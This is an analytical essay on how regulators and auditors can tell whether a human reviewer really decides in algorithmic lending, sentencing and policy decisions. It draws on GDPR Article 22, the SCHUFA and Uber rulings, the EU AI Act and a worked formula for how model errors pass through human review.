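# Human-in-the-Loop and Fully Automated Decisions: Where Algorithmic Oversight Should Focus

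## Why it matters whether a person makes the final decision

Banks, courts and governments use statistical models to help decide who gets credit, how to punish an offender and which public programmes deserve money. A decision is fully automated when the model's output takes effect without a person considering the individual case. Other decisions have a human in the loop, meaning a person who considers each case, or each body of evidence, and can change the outcome before it takes effect. The model's output and the person's judgement then produce a joint decision. The difference matters to regulators, auditors, courts and agencies overseeing these decisions, because an auditor can rerun software with one input changed but cannot do the same with a judge.

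In July 2015 a Finnish man in his thirties tried to buy building materials online on credit, and the finance company Svea Ekonomi turned him down. It first told him that it did not have to justify the decision. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, neither the company's own records nor the credit register showed any payment defaults, so an automated system scored him on his place of residence, gender, age and mother tongue. It gave fewer points for groups in which bad credit records were more common, and the company did not look at his income. Software then acted on the score. Investigators later worked out enough of the scoring to establish that a woman or a Swedish speaker would have got the loan. In 2018 a Finnish tribunal prohibited the practice and attached a conditional fine of €100,000. Equinet, the European network of equality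 bodies, reported that the ombudsman who brought the case believed other lenders scored people in a similar way. Another Finnish ombudsman classed the company's online credit service as automated decision-making under EU law, according to the European Data Protection Board's online notice *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019).

The sentencing case is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Loomis pleaded guilty to attempting to flee a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors also believed that he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. The judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a risk assessment tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss court. COMPAS rated Loomis on scales of one to ten for pretrial risk, general reoffending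 and violent reoffending, and all three scores were high. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk tools, and imposed consecutive terms of four and seven years, with six of the eleven years in confinement. Loomis could check the scores, the judge's stated reasons and the answers to 21 questions about his record, but not the weights COMPAS used, which its developer, Northpointe, treated as a trade secret. The judge later said that without COMPAS the sentence "would have been exactly the same". The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this and upheld the sentence. The judge's claim may well be true, but it can't be tested, because the same judge never sentenced Loomis without seeing the scores.

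Ministers deal less directly with the model. In May 2025 the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a British research institute, published the final report of its evaluation of Sure Start, a network of English children's centres that expanded in the 2000s. The evaluation estimated average effects. Children who had lived within 2.5 km of a centre were about one percentage point more likely to get five good grades in the GCSE exams at 16, against a baseline of 55 per cent. They were also one point more likely to have received a police caution, against a baseline of 9 per cent. Each pound spent returned an estimated £2.05 in the long run. That July, the UK government's *Government revives family services, supporting 500,000 more kids* announced over £500 million for up to 1,000 new "family hubs", meant to reach half a million more children. A Treasury minister's written answer, reproduced in Parallel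 Parliament's *Sure Start Programme* (2025), accepted the institute's assessment and linked the funding to it. An overseer can examine the estimates and, years later, measure how the hubs perform, but it is harder to establish how much the estimates influenced anyone. The education secretary also cited what she had seen Sure Start do in her own community and a promise the government had made.

The settings differ in how many comparable decisions an overseer can examine. A lender's software makes the same kind of decision repeatedly, so an overseer can measure its error rate. Judges also decide many cases, but the file and hearing differ each time, and two judges may interpret the same score differently. A government redesigns its early-years services perhaps once a decade, so an overseer cannot average over many such decisions, even though each may affect many children.

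### The claim under test

Rehill and Biddle (2023), in *Transparency Challenges in Policy Evaluation with Causal Machine Learning*, argue that when a human is in the loop "it becomes less important for oversight purposes to have a transparent model" than when the decision is fully automated. But the overseer then has to understand a joint decision by the human and the model, which they think may be just as daunting, since a human can be a more impenetrable black box than the software.

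They make this argument about policy evaluation with causal machine learning, a family of methods that estimate what difference a policy makes and for whom, instead of predicting what will happen. Their worked example applies one of these methods, the causal forest, to Australian survey data on education and earnings. Part of their argument is that evaluation is far removed from the final decision. In a companion paper, *Fairness Implications of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation with Machine Learning Methods*, Rehill and Biddle (2023) place evaluation five steps away from the decision in a standard model of the policy process, with analysis, consultation and value judgements in between. They call the power of such a model indirect. The policy-maker also has other evidence, or at least common sense, and usually decides for a whole system, whereas a lending model sorts individuals.

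Rehill and Biddle argue that a model can influence a policy-maker only through what the policy-maker understands of it. Suppose an analyst reduces a causal forest of 50,000 decision trees to a short linear equation, and the minister relies on that equation alone. In their view, an overseer then needs to understand the equation, and the forest is essentially irrelevant to accountability. If the minister has instead absorbed a detailed picture of the forest's patterns, the overseer needs tools good enough to recover that picture.

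This seems right about how the minister reasoned. It is weaker on whether the minister had sound evidence, because an error in the forest can pass into the equation and then into the policy without anyone misunderstanding anything. The Loomis case is similar. A reader of the transcript can follow what the judge made of the three bars he saw, but a defence expert testified that the court did not even know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

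Rehill and Biddle limit the claim in two ways. First, it concerns oversight on behalf of the people subject to a policy, which they call accountability. They think transparency matters more for the analysts and officials who use a causal model than for those who use a predictive one, because the whole purpose of a causal model is to inform its users. Second, they warn in the companion paper that a decision-maker who defers heavily enough to a model's estimates gives the model direct power, even if that person formally makes the decision.

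They discuss lending and sentencing mainly as a contrast. In these settings, they observe, a person using a model generally acts on a single prediction about a single case, without the five steps of distance. The person may also have other evidence. A judge has the defendant's history and the lawyers' arguments, while a loan officer may have little beyond the form that the software has already processed. Extending the claim to lending or sentencing would therefore require evidence, beyond the analogy, that the people making these decisions notice when the model is wrong and change the outcome for the better.

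### The basic concepts

Model transparency is the ability to get useful information about how a model reaches its outputs, and it comes in degrees. Loomis, for example, could verify that COMPAS had the right number of past arrests for him (twelve), but could not find out how much each arrest had raised his score.

One way to get transparency is to use an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow in full. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, give the example of point systems, which add up whole-number points for a person's characteristics. A bail scorecard might assign two points for a recent missed court date, one for a pending charge and one for being under 23, and recommend release below three points. A 30-year-old with a missed date and no pending charge scores two, so the scorecard recommends release. Anyone can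 see that a pending charge would have changed the recommendation, and anyone who thinks the age rule is unfair can identify exactly what to object to.

A model that averages thousands of decision trees offers no such view. The usual substitute is a post hoc explanation, in which a separate method accounts for one output after the fact. LIME, for instance, makes small changes to one person's data, records how the output moves, and fits a simple linear model to those movements. A loan applicant might learn from this that a short job history lowered her score by 30 points. That may fairly describe how the model behaves for people very like her, but it is an approximation and can be wrong for the next applicant.

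An override is a decision that departs from the model's recommendation. For example, a loan officer might lend to an applicant whose score falls below the bank's cut-off because the officer has seen the applicant's signed contract for a better job. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court, the state's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with COMPAS in about 10 per cent of cases because of circumstances the tool does not account for. Staff could meet that figure and still override the tool in the wrong cases, because it measures only how often they disagree.

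Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. For example, a loan officer might refuse an application because the software recommends refusal, even though the software lists the applicant's monthly income as €400 and the payslip in the file shows €4,000. Agreeing with the software is not enough to show bias, since the officer may have checked the recommendation and found it correct. Rehill and Biddle attribute the bias to false confidence among people who do not know how a tool works. If they are right, a human in the loop does not simply replace model transparency, because the human may need that transparency to perform well.

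An overseer sees outcomes only for some decisions, a problem known as selective labels. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, the lender grants 600, and 540 of those borrowers repay. The lender can report a repayment rate of 90 per cent, but it does not know how many of the other 400 would have repaid. If 300 would have, three quarters of its refusals were mistakes that it will never detect. Mitchell and colleagues point out that bail works the same way, because a defendant in jail has no chance to miss court or be arrested again. Analysts can extend the pattern found among borrowers to the people refused, or assume that past refusals were correct, but Mitchell and colleagues think such assumptions are unlikely to hold. Adding a person to the loop does not supply the missing outcomes, and it can complicate the problem because that person's judgement helps determine which outcomes anyone sees.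 In policy evaluation, the problem affects every case. No child grows up both with and without a Sure Start centre nearby, so evaluators cannot observe the effect on any one child and must estimate it from comparisons between children.

### What oversight is for

Overseers usually want accurate outcomes, fair treatment of groups, and an explanation for the person affected. A system can do well on one of these and badly on another.

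Accuracy depends on which outcome counts. A bail model predicts arrest or a missed court date, while a judge may also care whether the defendant has children to look after. Mitchell and colleagues note that a narrow focus on what the model measures can miss the larger goal. This problem is worse in sentencing. The Wisconsin Supreme Court listed deterrence, rehabilitation, retribution and segregation among the purposes of sentencing, and called a risk tool "a poor fit" for setting the length of a sentence. A judge who departs from an accurate score may be pursuing one of those other purposes, and that departure should not be counted as an error.

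The use of gender in scoring shows how accuracy and group fairness can conflict. In Finland, men defaulted more often than women, so the scoring system gave men fewer points, and the tribunal treated this as part of unlawful discrimination. In Wisconsin, the court accepted COMPAS's use of gender, reasoning that men and women reoffend at different rates and that a tool that ignored the difference would misclassify both. The legal questions differed (Loomis had argued due process, not equal protection), but the statistical practice was very similar. In policy evaluation, by contrast, fairness is a reason to show differences between groups. If a programme does less for a linguistic minority, Rehill and Biddle want the model to show this, because a minister needs to know about the gap to close it. A method that equalised estimates across groups would have hidden the Institute for Fiscal Studies'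 findings that children from ethnic minorities gained more from Sure Start in education and also saw larger increases in police cautions.

A person can receive a great deal of information about a decision and still not have a reason for it. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of an Austrian whom a mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that merely handing over the algorithm would not be a sufficient explanation, though telling the customer how far the result would have changed with different personal data might be. A clear reason can also be a bad one. Once investigators had worked out Svea Ekonomi's scoring, they could understand why it had refused the Finnish applicant, but the reason was unlawful.

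Model transparency therefore matters more for some of these aims than for others. With good outcome data, an overseer can measure a model's errors, overall and by group, without knowing how the model works. Explaining one person's result requires some knowledge of how the model produced it and, when a judge or loan officer made the final decision, an honest account of how that person used the output. When a policy changes, there is no single person to give such an account to. The closest equivalent in the Sure Start case is the minister's reply in Parallel Parliament. The minister says the government shares the institute's view that Sure Start had a positive impact, then describes the new funding, but does not mention the police cautions.

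## Establishing whether a person really decides

An overseer has to establish that a loan officer or judge made a decision at all before asking how that person used a model's output. A company can employ reviewers and include them in its process diagram, but if they approve whatever appears on the screen, the decisions are in substance fully automated. Several data protection laws apply their strictest duties only to decisions made without real human involvement, so a company may gain by claiming that a person decides.

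### The European rule

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. An organisation may fully automate such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. That intervention may come after the decision has taken effect, so offering it does not put a human in the loop.

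Under EU regulators' guidelines, a company cannot escape Article 22 by having someone glance at each result, even though a literal reading of the word "solely" would allow it. According to Metikoš's summary of the guidelines in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (2023), human involvement must be more than symbolic and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

Article 22 protects individuals from decisions about them. A minister who funds family hubs after reading the Sure Start estimates isn't making a decision about any particular child, so the article is of little use to someone overseeing policy evaluation. It has been used mainly in lending and employment.

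### When the score is already the decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that supplies credit scores to lenders. One lender refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and wanted some of it erased as incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its clients made the lending decisions.

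That defence failed in the Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. The court held that Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. It read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay. SCHUFA's calculation was automated, and its effect on OQ was significant because the German court that referred the case had found that banks refused credit "in almost all cases" when the score was low. Producing the score therefore counted as a decision in itself where the score "plays a determining role" in granting credit.

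The court was concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would fall outside Article 22 despite its influence, and OQ could not demand information about the scoring from SCHUFA. She could not get it from the bank either, because banks generally do not have it. The court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

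The judgment did not establish that SCHUFA had broken the law. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the German court still had to decide whether the score played a determining role in this refusal and, if so, whether an exception applied. The Court of Justice set no percentage at which reliance on a score becomes decisive. An overseer investigating a scoring company therefore has to study how its clients use the scores. Suppose a bank receives 2,000 applications with scores below its cut-off. If it lends to six of those applicants, the score is close to being the decision, but the case for treating it as the decision is much weaker if the bank lends to 500 after checking their income.

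This test measures the score's influence on the decision rather than the care staff take in reviewing it. A bank's staff could read every low-scoring file carefully and conclude each time that the score was right. The court did not examine whether they had done so, and its reasoning leaves some doubt about how it would treat a bank that could prove it.

Regulators and courts have since applied the reasoning beyond large credit agencies. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* reports that Austria's data protection authority found automated credit-scoring indicators unlawful under Article 22 in September 2025, and that a Berlin court in August 2026 upheld an order against a solar firm that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes.

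### Uber's reviewers

Uber, unlike SCHUFA, said its own employees made the final decision. Its software applied dozens of rules to detect driver fraud. Two members of a risk team then reviewed the case, and internal protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's findings. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, Uber deactivated an account only if both employees agreed. As described, this was a demanding review, and a Dutch court of first instance accepted it.

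On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding. The court did not regard the reviews as "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court (2023), a London barristers' chambers. Three of the four drivers who brought the case won on this point. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account, Uber had not shown how its employees influenced the decisions about those three, and the court saw no evidence that Uber had contacted them or let them respond. The firm says Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before closing the account, which made it plausible that a person had really intervened. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team spoke to a blocked driver and then based its decision on the conversation.

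An interview with the driver is imperfect evidence that a person really made the decision. An employee can call a driver after the outcome is settled, or reach a sound decision from trip records without calling anyone. The ruling is more useful as a guide to what kind of proof is needed. Uber had a protocol describing what its reviewers should do, but could not show what they had done in these cases.

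In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated driver deactivations between 2018 and 2022. The fine covered temporary blocks for suspected fraud and both temporary and permanent blocks for low customer ratings. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, reports that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. Uber has appealed. It says that people are now involved and that drivers can challenge a deactivation, according to Hennis's *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (2026).

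In the two Uber cases, the appeal court considered the permanent closure of accounts, which the risk team was supposed to review. The fine also covers the temporary block that could come before any such review. If software blocks a driver on Monday and an employee clears the driver on Friday, a fully automated decision has still taken away most of a week's income. An overseer should list every step that affects the person and establish who acted at each one, because a careful review at the end does not cover the earlier steps.

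Some steps happen too often for anyone to review each one. In Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a Dutch collective claim, the claimant argues that Uber also breaches Article 22 when software chooses which driver to offer each ride to and sets the driver's pay for it.

### A rule under revision

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. PPC Land describes the new version as a set of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It would state explicitly that a company may let software alone make a decision even if a person could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would replace a prohibition that has only limited exceptions.

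Member states seem to have had doubts too. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to have dropped the change. The Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026, but The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament will begin only after its members agree theirs. The existing Article 22 applies in the meantime.

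### Britain, California and France

The UK has moved away from the European prohibition. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, allows most such decisions if the organisation provides safeguards, including a way to obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Ministers can also make regulations defining what counts as meaningful involvement and what doesn't, so the test could change without a new Act.

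California's privacy regulator set a more detailed test in regulations it finalised in 2025. They cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in significant matters such as lending, housing and employment. For a person's involvement to count, that person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An overseer can check these requirements one by one, which is easier than judging whether involvement is "meaningful". The regulator gave businesses already using such technology until 1 January 2027 to comply.

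France has a stricter rule for judges. Article 47 of its 1978 data protection law, as amended, forbids courts from basing any decision that assesses a person's behaviour on automated processing meant to evaluate aspects of their personality. For courts, the article omits the word "solely", so a judge's involvement does not lift the ban. The ban is hard to enforce because, as in Loomis, a judge who has seen a risk score can say that the sentence rested on other grounds.

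### The AI Act's duty to make oversight possible

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include those that assess individuals' creditworthiness and those that help judges interpret facts and law. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard it or stop the system. A company cannot avoid this duty by adding a reviewer, because it must still equip that reviewer to oversee the system.

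The EU's human oversight requirement for high-risk AI does not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products, to 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). Companies also have little guidance on how to meet the requirement. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody has said exactly how to comply or who the human is supposed to be.

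### Why a token reviewer is attractive

Suppose a lender's software refuses 50,000 applications a year. Under Article 22 the lender must qualify for an exception, offer safeguards, and give applicants information about the logic involved. It then hires two clerks to confirm the refusals, and their salaries may well cost less than compliance. If a regulator accepts that the clerks decide, those duties no longer apply, although no applicant gets a different result.

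The applicant may also be unable to find out how the decision was made. In the Uber cases, the Amsterdam court held that the GDPR's right to information about a decision's logic covers only fully automated decisions. An applicant who suspects that the human review is a formality may therefore have to show this before getting the information needed to show it. Metikoš criticises this narrow reading because an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person has the final say, and notes that Austria's regulator had taken a broader view in 2020. A regulator that can demand records is better placed than the applicant to find out whether the reviewer really decides.

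Courts have weakened the incentive by looking past job titles. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, would go further. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) recommends presuming that a decision is automated wherever staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations. The document offers practical advice and disclaims any legal interpretation, but the presumption is consistent with the Uber case, which the company lost because it could not explain what its employees had contributed. The presumption would be hard on a small lender whose officers read every file but keep no notes. But only the lender can create the evidence, and a short note on each file would be enough to start.

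### Checking the reviewer's position

The EDPS lists twelve mistaken assumptions about human oversight. Some concern the technology, such as the assumption that a system will refer unusual cases to a person. The system may fail to detect that a case is unusual, so if people review only the cases it refers, an overseer should treat the rest as fully automated. Most of the other assumptions concern the reviewer, and an overseer can check whether they hold.

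The overseer should first check whether reviewers have the authority to change a decision, because without it their review cannot affect the outcome. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could formally override the category, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above. A written policy would not have revealed that, so the overseer should interview reviewers without their managers present and ask one of them to demonstrate an override on the live system. If accepting a recommendation takes one click but changing it takes a form and a supervisor's signature, the reviewer has less freedom than the policy suggests. According to PPC Land's summary of the Dutch regulator's 2025 draft guidance, reviewers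 must also use their authority when a case warrants it.

Next, the overseer should look at what the reviewer sees and when. A loan officer who sees only a score of 512 and a cut-off of 550 has no grounds for disagreeing. To catch a €4,000 income recorded as €400, the officer needs the payslip as well as the software's summary of it. System logs may show whether reviewers open the underlying documents or go straight to the approval button. The EDPS recommends checking whether reviewers do better when they record their own judgement before seeing the system's, as some radiologists already do.

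Training should cover the tool's mistakes. In the Basque Country, police and judges used a tool to score the risk of severe violence by a partner, but according to the EDPS they often lacked the training to interpret the scores and were unsure how to use them in decisions. The EDPS recommends showing reviewers real examples of failure, citing research that this can reduce automation bias. An interviewer can ask each reviewer to name a type of case that the tool gets wrong, because a reviewer who cannot name one will struggle to spot it in a queue.

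Incentives can discourage reviewers from using their own judgment even when they have everything else they need to do so. From 2016 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices when the two did not match. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. The EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review, under performance targets that rewarded volume over accuracy. An overseer should ask for the reviewers' targets and find out what happens after a mistake. If a loan officer has to explain every override that ends in default but never has to explain rejecting a good applicant on the software's advice, agreeing with the software is safer for the officer's career.

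### Minutes per case

An overseer can estimate how much time reviewers have for each decision without observing them. Suppose a lender's software sends 1,200 applications a day to ten reviewers. Each works seven and a half hours, including an hour and a half of breaks, meetings and administration. That leaves the team 3,600 minutes for reviewing, or three minutes per application. If the lender requires two people to review each case, as Uber did, each person has 90 seconds.

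The overseer then needs to find out how long a proper review takes, for example by timing experienced officers on a sample of files. If it takes 12 minutes, the team can properly review 300 applications a day, a quarter of the queue. Reviewing the whole queue would take 40 people. Averages can also hide how the team divides its time. If it spends 12 minutes on each of 200 difficult cases, it has 72 seconds for each of the remaining 1,000. Time-stamped logs would show this, and they are more reliable than a manager's estimate.

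Social media moderators, who often work for subcontractors, have to assess posts that software has flagged as potentially harmful "within seconds", according to the EDPS, which draws on 2020 work by Gillespie. That may be enough time for an obvious image. However, the EDPS notes that judging whether a picture shows an offence takes longer than confirming that it shows someone driving. Reviewing a loan file or a criminal record is closer to judging an offence. Too little time can make real review impossible, but having enough time does not prove that the reviewer used it.

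### Reading the override record

The number of overrides is the easiest evidence to misread, even though it looks the most direct. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. The EDPS says this raises questions about whether the officers exercised independent judgement, but the rate alone cannot establish whether they did. If a model is right in 98 per cent of cases, a reviewer who corrects every mistake and makes none will override it 2 per cent of the time, the same rate as a reviewer who changes one case in 50 at random and catches almost none of the model's mistakes.

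A low override rate becomes informative when the overseer has separate evidence of the model's errors. If testing shows that a model is wrong in 3 per cent of cases and reviewers changed none of the last 10,000 decisions, about 300 errors probably went through. Calculating how many errors reviewers catch takes more data, but the overseer can learn a good deal from the review records before then. Overrides that cite a payslip or a corrected address show that someone looked beyond the score. If one member of a ten-person team made all the overrides, the other nine may be approving automatically. Files on which the reviewer agreed with the model deserve the same attention, since a note explaining the agreement is also evidence of review.

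Planted cases are a more direct test. Airport security systems insert fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals, then show screeners whether they caught them. An overseer could ask a lender to plant invented applications in the same way, some with an obvious conflict between the documents and the recommendation. Reviewers who miss most of these conflicts are not providing much of a check.

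These checks are most useful in high-volume lending. In sentencing, the overseer will usually find that the judge decides, even though the score may have influenced the sentence. A minister's authority is rarely in doubt, so the overseer should instead ask whether the minister saw the evaluation's uncertainties and less welcome findings, or only a summary that an official had already turned into a recommendation.

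## Calculating how model errors pass through human review

A loan officer who uses their own judgment can correct a model's mistakes, but can also change recommendations that were right. Three numbers determine the net effect. The model error rate, e, is the share of recommendations that are wrong. The catch rate, c, is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer corrects. The false override rate, s, is the share of right recommendations that the reviewer wrongly changes. The formula below combines them and is a simple illustration, not a result from a published study. It assumes a decision with two possible outcomes, such as granting or refusing a loan, so changing a wrong recommendation always makes it right.

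### The formula

A final decision is wrong if the model made a mistake and the reviewer missed it, or if the model was right and the reviewer changed the result. Missed mistakes make up e(1 − c) of all cases, which is the share the model gets wrong multiplied by the share of those that the reviewer misses. False overrides make up (1 − e)s, the share the model gets right multiplied by the share of those that the reviewer spoils. Together they give:

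joint error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)s

Suppose a lender's model assesses 10,000 applications and gets 10 per cent wrong. Its officers catch 30 per cent of the mistakes and wrongly change 2 per cent of the right recommendations. The model makes 1,000 mistakes, of which the officers correct 300 and miss 700. They also wrongly change 180 of the 9,000 right recommendations, so the lender ends up with 880 wrong decisions, 120 fewer than with the model alone. At three minutes a file, the officers spend 500 hours on review, or just over four hours for each net error avoided.

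The lender could now buy a better model or help its officers catch more.

| | e | c | s | Errors, model alone | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 30% | 2% | 1,000 | 880 |
| Model errors halved | 5% | 30% | 2% | 500 | 540 |
| Catch rate doubled | 10% | 60% | 2% | 1,000 | 580 |

Halving the model's errors gives the lowest total of the three after review, but the lender would then do better still without the officers.

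The formula can also be written as s + e(1 − c − s), so any change in the model's error rate changes the joint error rate by 1 − c − s times as much. That factor is 0.68 for these officers, so removing 500 model mistakes removes only 340 wrong decisions. If officers never override the model, c and s are both zero and every model error becomes a wrong decision. If c and s add up to one, the model's accuracy no longer affects the result. This is true of a perfect reviewer, but also of an officer who ignores the model and finds its difficult cases no harder than the rest. If she gets 80 per cent of cases right on her own, she corrects 80 per cent of the model's mistakes and spoils 20 per cent of its right answers. Rehill and Biddle's claim that a human in the loop makes the model less important to examine applies much better to her than to an officer who approves nearly everything.

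### When review reduces errors

Review helps when the mistakes it corrects, ec, outnumber the ones it adds, (1 − e)s, which means that c/s must exceed (1 − e)/e. A model with a 10 per cent error rate makes nine right recommendations for every wrong one, so the catch rate must be more than nine times the false override rate. For the officers in the example, it is 15 times, so their review helps. At a 5 per cent error rate, it would have to be more than 19 times, so their review would add more mistakes than it corrects. They break even at a model error rate of 6.25 per cent.

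An equivalent test is whether more than half of the overrides are right. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* (2026) reports that radiologists overrode an AI tool in about 2 per cent of more than 32,000 scans and were right nearly nine times in ten. Their overrides pass the test easily, but the catch rate is still unknown. Roughly 570 of some 640 overrides were right, which would be almost all of the tool's mistakes if it made 600, but fewer than one in five if it made 3,000.

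Reviewers can also fail the test. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 48 doctors, over a third of them still final-year students, classified 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal with an AI system's advice. The doctors were told that the system was 96 per cent accurate, but it was right on 90 per cent of the first ten recordings, then 60 per cent, 50 per cent and finally none. On the first ten, the doctors were right 81 per cent of the time, worse than the system alone. By the formula, they must have changed at least 9 per cent of its right recommendations.

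On the last ten recordings every recommendation was wrong, so the doctors' accuracy of 58 per cent was also their catch rate. The mismatch between sound and picture gave them an extra clue on these recordings. Even so, only six of the 48 doctors reported afterwards, without prompting, that the system had got worse. Half of the doctors had to record their own classification before seeing the system's, the arrangement that the EDPS suggests testing. This did not improve accuracy overall, and on the last ten recordings that group scored 52 per cent, against 65 per cent for the others.

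The value of review also depends on how certain the model is. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), 1,501 people judged whether statements were true after seeing an AI model's estimate of the probability. Review made almost no difference overall, with people right 73.5 per cent of the time and the AI alone 73.3 per cent. But when the AI's estimate was 50 per cent, people were right 62 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for the AI. When the estimate was below 33 per cent or above 69 per cent, they would have done better to copy the AI. The ratio predicts this pattern, because for review to improve accuracy at even odds, the catch rate only has to exceed the false override rate, while at 95 per cent certainty it has to be more than 19 times as high.

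In a second experiment, letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about and leaving the rest to people raised accuracy to 74.9 per cent, from 72.3 per cent when people decided everything. This advantage may not last: Agarwal and colleagues estimated that if a leading model from mid-2026 replaced the experiment's 2024 model, even the best division of work would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. The participants were members of the public checking facts, however, and an experienced loan officer with a payslip may have more information that the model lacks.

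### Rates that move with the model

The figure of 540 errors assumes that officers behave the same way after the model improves, but they may not. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 CVs and varied the quality of the AI advice they received. According to an abstract published by Innovation Growth Lab, recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the worse one, who spent longer on the CVs and were less likely to automatically select the candidate the AI recommended.

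Checking less can be a sensible response to a better model. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who weighs the time spent checking a draft against the time lost if an error is missed. In one example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten to fix, and 600 to deal with if it is missed. The worker should check for about 12 minutes if 10 per cent of drafts contain an error, and about nine minutes if 5 per cent do. The share of errors caught falls from 92 to 83 per cent, and 0.85 per cent of drafts go out wrong in both cases. The better model saves time but doesn't improve the finished work until its error rate drops below 0.85 per cent, at which point checking is no longer worthwhile.

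That worker knows the true error rate. Lijo also tested an AI reviewer on AI-written briefs and told it that the drafter made errors a tenth as often as it really did. The reviewer checked seven fewer of each brief's nine figures and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of briefs instead of none. The experiment used a single AI model, so it is weak evidence about people, but it suggests checking what a lender tells its officers about the software's accuracy.

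People also miss a larger share of mistakes when mistakes are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate rose four-fold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50 to 1 per cent. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets are rare, people still distinguish them from other items about as well, but become much more willing to answer that nothing is there. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, a possible sign of publication bias, so the true effect may be smaller than the average across the comparisons.

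This research is mostly about visual search, which is a different task from reading a loan file, but if the effect carries over, c and s will both fall as the model improves. Suppose halving the model's errors makes the lender's officers more reluctant to override, so that s drops from 2 to 1 per cent. If they can still tell right from wrong recommendations as well as before, their catch rate under the standard signal-detection model will be about 21 per cent. They then miss 394 of 500 mistakes and spoil 95 right recommendations. That makes 489 errors, fewer than the 540 in the table and slightly fewer than the model's 500 alone. So officers can catch a smaller share of mistakes and still produce fewer errors overall.

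### Costs and groups

Whether that is an improvement depends on which errors remain. In the lender example, the same officers reviewing the better model's decisions correct 150 mistakes and add 190. If each corrected mistake was a bad loan that would have cost €8,000, and each added mistake is the refusal of a good borrower who would have paid €1,000 in interest, review saves the lender about €1 million. That figure leaves out the harm to the 190 people wrongly refused.

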